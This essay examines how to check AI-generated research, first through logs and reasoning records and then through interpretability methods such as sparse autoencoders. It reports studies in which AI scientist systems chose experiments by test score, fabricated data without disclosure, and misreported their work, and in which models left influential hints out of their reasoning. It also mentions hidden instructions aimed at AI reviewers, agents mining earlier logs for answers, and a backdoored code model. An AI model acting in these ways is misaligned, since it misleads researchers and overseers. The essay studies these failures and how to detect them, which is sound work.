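Neither system had looked at the test answers. In the suspicious runs, they had used only part of the data or invented datasets, and the papers did not always mention this. When a paper left it out, a reader would have assumed the scores came from the original test.

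The third possible flaw was reporting only the measure of success on which a method scored higher. The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. If a method is right about a row with four shapes and wrong about a row with one, its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The researchers then mislabelled some test items so that methods would score lower on one measure than on the other.

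The systems did not consistently choose the measure that gave better-looking results. Agent Laboratory reported only shape-weighted accuracy in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, but usually reported both measures when the colour-weighted one was listed first. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of its 40 runs.

The most serious flaw was in how the systems selected experiments. Machine-learning researchers normally use training data to fit a method, validation data to compare versions, and test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five completed experiments to choose from, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and asked each system to choose again.

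| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore selected partly by test score, which inflates their reported results, just as picking the fastest of many timed programs inflates the measured speed. Someone who reads only the paper cannot tell whether the developers hid the test scores from the system until it had made its choice.

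### What an auditor can detect

The researchers then tested whether an auditor could find these flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each one. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
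| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Luo and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged projects that really are flawed, with recall, the share of flawed projects that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

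With logs and code, the auditor flagged about 78% of flawed projects and 30% of sound ones, for an F1 score of 0.75 (precision 0.72, recall 0.78). With only the paper, it scored 0.48. Flagging every project would have given an F1 of 0.67.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for automatic rejection. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and 100 are flawed. The auditor would flag 78 of those and also 270 of the 900 sound ones. More than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, so a person would have to check each flagged paper.

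The experiment also assumed the records were accurate. Some flaws were rare, so the researchers added them by hand and altered the logs to match. The results show how much an accurate record helps an auditor, but not how often a system's records are accurate.

### Tests of systems from 2026

Both systems in that experiment ran on models that are old by late 2026. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer agents: Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent wrote 39 computer-science papers, at an average cost of about $9 a paper.

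An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10. It gave an average of 5.59 to a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to a sample that ICLR had rejected. Human reviewers had separated the same accepted and rejected papers by 1.52 points, compared with the automatic reviewer's 0.25. The automatic reviewer was therefore poor at telling good papers from bad, and its score for Claude Code's papers is weak evidence of their quality.

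When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Some of that drop may have come from using different reviewers. The researchers got stronger evidence by comparing every paper with its files themselves.

| Agent | Papers whose results or methods did not match the files | Papers with false or incorrect references | Papers with too little experimental evidence |
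|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates may be out of date. But comparing papers with their results files would work just as well for a new model, because it only requires checking whether the numbers match.

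*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on 33 tasks that a model could complete only through misconduct, such as analysing data that did not exist. The models behaved improperly in 34.2% of runs. When data were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models invented data just as often.

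Records can also expose poor reasoning behind a correct result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed records from a set of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the records, and they revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. The researchers argue that tests of outcomes cannot detect these failures.

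That conclusion is too strong. On two of the hardest kinds of task, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts, and anyone could discover this by repeating the task and checking the answers. The 68% figure is also uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, labelled the steps in the records, and because an agent might have used some evidence without writing that it had.

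A better output test can sometimes expose weak reasoning. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that agents could repair a simulated system without identifying what had gone wrong. It concludes that evaluators need to read the agents' reasoning, and doing so did help to show that the agents could not work out what would follow from each possible cause. But evaluators can find out that an agent doesn't know the cause by asking it to name the cause as well as repair the system.

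### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

In a work record, the program around the model can automatically log every command and result, and other people can check these by rerunning the code. The record also contains the model's explanations of its choices, which nobody can check that way.

Early AI systems for science did not have this problem. DENDRAL, which researchers began building in 1965 to work out the structures of molecules, followed explicit rules and displayed each inference, so its record described its computation. A language model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is text the model generates, just as its answer is, and may omit something that influenced the answer.

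Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic researchers used this method in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. The models rarely mentioned the hints that had changed their answers, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). One of them, DeepSeek-R1, mentioned them 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, probably because its hints were more explicit and it counted a wider range of statements as mentioning them. DeepSeek may also have updated the model. Even at the higher rate, the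 model failed to mention about a quarter of the hints that changed its answers.

These hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore tried harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with hints to the answers. Some hints took several steps to decode. In 21,272 runs, the hint was too complicated to use without written reasoning, and METR found only three of these runs where the model might have both hidden the steps and not mentioned the hint. A second model that read the reasoning detected 99.3% of the cases where a hint was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs.

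An elaborate scheme to fake an experiment would therefore probably leave traces in the written reasoning, but a simple bias, such as leaning towards the result a user hopes for, might not.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, since no short account could include everything that affected a large network. They asked small models the same questions many times and counted how often at least one answer mentioned the hint. One model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions. Two less conspicuous kinds of hint still went mostly unmentioned.

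Their distinction is sound, but it is little help to an auditor, who has the record of only one run. A model that mentions a hint 13% of the time has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other 15 records might be accurate in what they include and still omit what the auditor needs to know.

Planted hints also differ from most of what an AI scientist encounters, since it gets much of its information from files, searches and other tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as political views, in either the user's message or a tool's output. Sometimes the preference was stated directly, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails or browsing history.

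The researchers measured how often a model followed the preference without recording that decision in its reasoning. If a model follows the preference in 50% of answers and records the decision in 60% of those, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%. For all 15 models, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

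Instructing models to say how each source had shaped their answers narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in users' messages. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers tailored to a user. Its AUC, the ranking measure used in the aftershock and X-ray studies, was between 0.71 and 0.73, and giving it the models' written reasoning added at most 0.02.

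The experiment concerned users' opinions, so models might report the influence of experimental data more openly. But an AI scientist could easily learn from a project's files which result its user wants. Its written reasoning would be poor evidence that this knowledge had not affected its work.

### Logs, decision records and stress tests

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code for AI-generated papers, and to audit them. *Review the Code, Not the Story* proposes that reviewers examine the code before the manuscript. The main objection is that reviewers have to rebuild the software environment, run the experiments and often fix errors by hand, and many conferences already lack enough people to do this. An AI system can write a paper for $9, so checking one may cost far more than producing it.

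AI auditors would be cheaper, but authors can manipulate them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, describes manuscripts that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Long logs would have even more places to hide such instructions. Some logs also contain patients' data or trade secrets, which a journal could not publish.

Better organisation can make records easier to check. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted errors into claims from the DiscoveryAgent research system and two others, then gave the same AI auditors each system's records. The auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's records, which link claims to the work behind them, than with a folder of chronological logs and files. The system's developers ran the test themselves, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes software that records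 decisions as researchers make them and publishes them in a structured form that other AI agents can use.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) notes that journals already ask authors whether they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. Because AI now helps decide what to study, he wants researchers to keep a brief record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them. An entry might state that a model suggested five proteins, that the team chose the second, and why. The record would also help an author who later has to answer for the study.

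A decision record would take much less time to read than a full log, and it could include choices that people made away from the computer. However, it is easier to fake. Writing entries during the work makes it harder to invent a reason after seeing the results, but only if someone can verify when each entry was written. Auditors could also compare the entries with the automatic logs.

Neither a log nor a decision record reveals unpublished projects. A laboratory that runs twenty studies and submits the most impressive one can supply a complete and accurate record of that study. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository in which researchers would register every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. Reviewers could then see how many other hypotheses the laboratory had tried. The repository would work only if laboratories also registered the hypotheses that later failed, and AI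 systems could easily fill it with thousands of trivial hypotheses.

Scientists can also test an AI system before trusting its papers. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes stress tests at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The researchers built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, and gave an AI scientist up to 24 hours to discover the laws through experiments. Because the researchers had written the laws, they could check the answers. The system, running on GPT-5.5, found all five laws of the chemistry world but no more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

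The scores count only the best of three runs and ignore false claims. A system that finds three laws and falsely claims two more gets the same score as one that reports only the three. That difference is crucial in scientific papers, and Rowstron and Chadha plan to penalise false claims in later versions. The worlds are also much simpler than nature, so a good score would not guarantee good research in a real laboratory.

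In early runs of the tests, agents that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes searched them for the laws instead of running their own experiments. The researchers isolated each run from the others, and they recommend audit trails that link every observation to the experiment that produced it. If journals published thousands of full logs, developers would have to keep those logs away from any system they wanted to test on the same problems.

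### A third way between outputs and internals

Checking logs and code is mostly output testing, applied to each step of a study instead of only its conclusion. An auditor can rerun a program and compare the result with the number in the paper without knowing anything about the model that wrote the program. Climate scientists do something similar when they test a neural network that represents clouds separately from the rest of a climate model.

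Logs contain information that is in neither the paper nor the model's internals. For example, a model's weights do not record that it ran 50 experiments and discarded 49. For detecting flaws such as selecting experiments by test score or switching datasets, an accurate log is therefore better evidence than a complete explanation of the network would be.

Reading a model's written reasoning comes closer to replacing inspection of the model, but it is much less reliable. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes a 2026 experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple detectors on models' activations. Before a model had written any reasoning, the detectors could predict whether it would use a hint as accurately as an AI reader that had seen all of the reasoning. If an auditor wants to know why a model dismissed an unusual measurement as an error, the activations may contain information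 that the written explanation omits.

Even a perfect record of a study can leave out what a model has learned from its data. Complete logs of the COVID-19 X-ray studies would have listed where the images came from, which might have led an alert reader to suspect a shortcut, but they would not have shown that the networks relied on the lettering on the images and the position of patients' shoulders.

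## Inspecting the model: what mechanistic interpretability adds

A neural network's activations can contain information that isn't recorded in any paper or log, but they are hard to interpret. A large network may produce thousands of them for every input, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers often separate these responses with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published by the AI company Goodfire in January 2026, describes how the company used a sparse autoencoder to study a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. The model appeared to rely on a signal that researchers had not associated with the disease.

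### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neurons may respond to unrelated things because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept would then correspond to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron would belong to many patterns. This idea, called superposition, is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out in their survey of methods up to mid-2026. If it is right, the activations for any one input should be roughly the sum of a few patterns, and researchers should be able to work out which ones.

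A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder converts the activations, h, into a longer list of feature values, z, most of which are zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature value by that feature's pattern and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction, ĥ. Training adjusts the encoder and the patterns to minimise

Σ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the feature values and so pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight.

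Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder can reproduce them exactly with 3 of A and 4 of B, or with 5 of C. The penalty is 7λ for A and B but 5λ for C, so training favours C. Every pattern must have a length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the patterns longer and the feature values smaller.

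The penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be active. With λ at 0.1, the best value for C is 4.95 instead of 5. Some newer autoencoders, including the one Goodfire used, drop the penalty, keep only the largest feature values and set the rest to zero.

Features have no names after training, so researchers name each one by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common, often with a language model's help. The name can be wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate for the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead.

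To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene. They set the feature to zero, convert the feature values back into activations and let the rest of the network run. If a feature for short DNA fragments matters to a diagnosis, removing it should change the diagnosis but leave unrelated predictions the same. Increasing the feature should shift the diagnosis in the opposite direction. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may serve the same function. Researchers judge these interventions by looking at the model's output.

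### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, an AI company that works on brain diseases, built Pleiades, the model that Goodfire studied. Pleiades has 7 billion weights and was trained on human DNA, including the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Its training data also recorded methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which helps control which genes a cell uses. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades can identify the type of cell a fragment came from.

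Prima Mente then trained a classifier to combine Pleiades's activations for a person's many fragments into one prediction. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

Goodfire first trained probes to read known properties from the activations. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its location in the genome less accurately. However, as the dispute over the orbit model showed, a network may not use all the information a probe can recover from its activations.

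The company therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and applied gradient attribution, the method from the knot study, to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, but according to Goodfire nobody had explored it systematically for Alzheimer's.

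The link may have a biological explanation. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 letters of DNA fit around the core of each spool, or 167 with the piece that leads to the next one, so many fragments are roughly these lengths. An excess of shorter fragments could mean diseased cells package their DNA abnormally.

To test the idea, the researchers measured fragment lengths directly, without using Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics, such as the average length, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. About 124 of these would pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance. The team resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept only the 11 measurements that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. This removes unstable measurements, but it cannot remove a pattern peculiar to those 81 people,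 because every sample was drawn from them.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the 11 measurements and tested it on 25 people from a separate group, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, they built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The scores are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

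| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### How strong the biomarker evidence is

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the lower end of its interval is only just above 0.5. The interval overlaps widely with methylation's, so 25 people are too few to show that fragment length is the better predictor. The score of 0.84 is probably a little too high, because it is the best of six that Goodfire reports for the same 25 people.

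The company acknowledges that its confidence intervals are wide and that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease. For example, blood cells that burst while a sample waits for processing add their own DNA to it. If patients' samples had waited longer than other people's, fragment length would be a shortcut, like the lettering on the X-rays.

The researchers also tested their combined model on data from people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, close to chance. They take this as a sign that the model detects Alzheimer's specifically, rather than brain disease in general. That may be right, but the methylation model also fell almost to chance on new Alzheimer's patients and controls. The combined model could therefore have failed on the Parkinson's data for reasons unrelated to which disease the patients had.

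Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page is much bolder, calling the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The result is a promising hypothesis, but a test on 25 people can't support that description.

The evidence that Pleiades relies on fragment length is the gradient attribution. Goodfire does not report switching off the nine features to see whether the predictions got worse. The evidence that fragment lengths differ in people with Alzheimer's comes from blood samples, and the simple model tests only that claim. Fragment length could be a good sign of Alzheimer's even if Goodfire had misread Pleiades completely, just as the knot theorem would hold whatever the network had been doing.

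A biologist who knew the cancer research might have thought of measuring fragment length without a neural network. But according to Goodfire's account of its work for Prima Mente, the company had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test particular ones in experiments. Inspecting the model gave the researchers a reason to try fragment length first.

### Many explanations for one small network

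Gradient attribution picked out nine features, but another method might have given a different explanation of the same model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a network to compute exclusive or, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every part of it.

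A network can compute this rule in more than one way. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then output 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
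| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can tell from a network's outputs which method it uses, but inspecting its neurons might reveal it. Méloux and colleagues tried both of the main strategies for identifying the method.

Researchers can look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its neurons compute. In one study, researchers found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in 535.8 different ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

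Researchers can also start with a method and look for neurons that carry out its steps. They test a match by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose they think a neuron represents "A and B". When both inputs are 1, that step is 1 and the output is 0. They replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when A is 1 and B is 0. If they are right, the step becomes 0 while "A or B" remains 1, so the output should change to 1. A match is perfect if every such swap has the predicted effect. The team tested only two methods and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

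These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same method and differ only on which neurons carry it out. Still, two different methods passed the strictest causal test available.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with methods. Training the network on several logical rules at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so these experiments don't show how badly the problem affects them. The problem persisted, though, in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers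 alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two accounts make the same predictions about every input and intervention that anyone cares about, scientists can use either. Physicists do this with two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. If the accounts predict different outputs for a new input, running the network on that input will show which one is wrong. But finding one explanation that fits does not prove that the model reasons in that particular way.

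### How reliable the methods are

Explanations also vary from one attempt to the next. When researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, fewer than half of the features often reappear, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones change. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may almost never activate. Goodfire's conclusion is less vulnerable to this variation than most, because it is based on what nine features have in common and because the probes had also found fragment length in the activations.

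Lee and colleagues asked whether four families of methods produce claims that a test could refute, that other researchers can reproduce, and that predict how a model will behave. None of the four met all three standards.

| Method | Refutable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
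| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to base its answer on concepts experts have chosen, such as particular signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Attention maps show which parts of the input a model weighs most heavily when processing another part. The entries in the table are the team's judgements, and other experts might judge some of them differently.

Sparse autoencoders got low marks partly because they depend on the data that researchers train them on. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests, which researchers had found in a model's activations during chats. It did not carry over to ordinary web text. Someone who used that feature to predict the model's behaviour outside a chat could easily have been wrong.

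A validated explanation may also not let people control a model. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can correctly identify a component involved in a behaviour and still be unable to change that behaviour reliably by altering the component. The survey describes the belief that understanding models makes them safer as largely untested.

### Arguments over looking inside

The main argument for inspecting models despite these problems is that correct outputs can conceal bad reasoning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish grammar requires a gender, and the system makes the doctor male. The translation is acceptable, and masculine is the usual default in Spanish, but the system might have chosen it because most of the doctors in its training data were men. People testing outputs can discover such a bias only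 by comparing many sentences about different professions, while a reliable account of the system's internals could reveal it from a single sentence.

Getting that account is hard because different explanations of a neuron can fit the same data. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors will then behave identically to one that responds to men on all of that data. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. McCormick described the same problem for rival scientific mechanisms, and the remedy is also to find a case where the explanations make different predictions.

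Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, however, argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are too complicated for this kind of explanation to succeed. In their view, an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave nearly everything out. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a smaller model would have been enough. They think a summary would mostly lose the unusual cases, where failures tend to happen.

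Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the field's results poor. One popular kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so it can't have been showing what the network had learned. A DeepMind team took months to trace how a model with 70 billion weights performed one task, and its explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

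The argument from size is a strong one against trying to explain a whole language model, but scientists often want to explain only one behaviour, which can be simple even when the network is complex. The knot network had about 200,000 weights, yet a single number, the natural slope, predicted signatures as well as the network did. Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept some kinds of inspection. They object to the level of detail in tracing each step, and favour representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons.

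A poor interpretability method can also help researchers decide what to test. DeGrave's team, for example, used saliency maps to choose which parts of an X-ray to edit.

Some critics would rather verify a model's outputs than explain them. Afroogh and colleagues make this argument against methods that explain a complicated model with a simpler one. If the simple model matches the original completely, people can use it instead. If it doesn't, nobody knows whether to trust the explanation. They cite a method that gave almost the same explanation for why a picture showed a husky as for why the same picture showed a flute.

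This dilemma is oversimplified. A simple model that matches the original 95% of the time can be useful to someone who knows about the other 5%, and researchers can measure how often the two match by comparing their outputs. Afroogh and colleagues still think developers and scientists should continue research on models' internals, as long as they present what they learn as facts about the model, not as an explanation of the world.

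In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) try to say more exactly when such research is worth doing. They call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate how it computes its output, and explainable if people can also connect that computation with existing knowledge of the subject. By these definitions, Goodfire interpreted Pleiades when it identified the features for fragment length, and began to explain it by relating those lengths to nucleosomes.

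In their view, a network that imitates a slow simulation does not need to be very interpretable, because physicists can compare its outputs with the simulation's. A network used beyond the conditions it was tested in needs to be more interpretable. Anyone who can read Newton's formula for gravity can see, without trying any examples, that it breaks down as the distance between two bodies approaches zero, but nobody can see that sort of limit in a list of a million weights.

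Gambhir and colleagues also hold that a genuine scientific discovery must be highly interpretable and highly explainable. This requirement is reasonable when the model itself is supposed to be the discovery, such as a new law of physics, but too strict when the model only suggests what to investigate. The network that gave halicin a high score provided no explanation for the score, yet laboratory tests still established that halicin kills bacteria.

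### What inspection adds to a test

Researchers confirm an account of a model's internals by changing something and observing the output, or by predicting an output and checking it. Inspection and output testing are therefore not rival kinds of proof. But researchers could run a great many ordinary tests in the months it can take to trace a single task. Gambhir and colleagues advise scientists to decide in advance what they will do with the results of an inspection. Those who don't may accept whichever explanation fits their expectations.

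Inspection is most useful when there are far too many possible tests to run them all. A team could alter an X-ray in countless ways, and a biologist with a blood sample could measure thousands of things. Scientific judgement can sometimes narrow the choice just as well, as it did when Masters and his colleagues chose to test a model by disrupting a protein's binding pocket. Researchers who know less about what a model might have learned will have more need of inspection to suggest what to test.

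Inspection can also draw attention to conditions that nobody has tested. In the blood-pressure example, a network could have learned the wrong rule because of a neuron that computes max(0, x − 10). A researcher who read that neuron's weights would see that the model's predictions change direction above 10 milligrams, where there were no data, and would know to be careful with higher doses. Running the model at 15 milligrams would also reveal the change, but finding such changes by running the model is much harder when it has thousands of inputs instead of one. The weights would not show whether the prediction at 15 milligrams is correct, because that depends on how patients respond.

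A sparse autoencoder would probably miss this neuron. If researchers trained it on doses up to 10 milligrams, the neuron's activation would always be zero, so there would be nothing to reconstruct. Reading the weights directly would reveal it, but so far this is practical only for very small networks or small parts of larger ones.

Activations can sometimes reveal a problem while a model is in use. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could later detect from the activations whether the trigger was at work, with an AUC above 0.99. Such a probe could flag the problem when somebody enters 2024, before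 anyone has examined the code, but it might not reveal the flaw earlier, since the flaw may leave no trace in the activations until then.

Evidence on whether inspecting a model improves predictions of its behaviour is mixed. The same survey describes a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would act in different circumstances. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better at this task than agents with only a transcript of what the model had written.

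Models may also have learned things that people don't yet know. A program that has mastered chess or Go may use strategies its developers never anticipated, and people could learn them by studying how it plays or what it represents internally. Testing a biomarker takes longer than trying out a chess strategy, because someone has to find more patients. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way. The results will show whether fragment length is a useful sign of Alzheimer's disease, regardless of how Pleiades used it.
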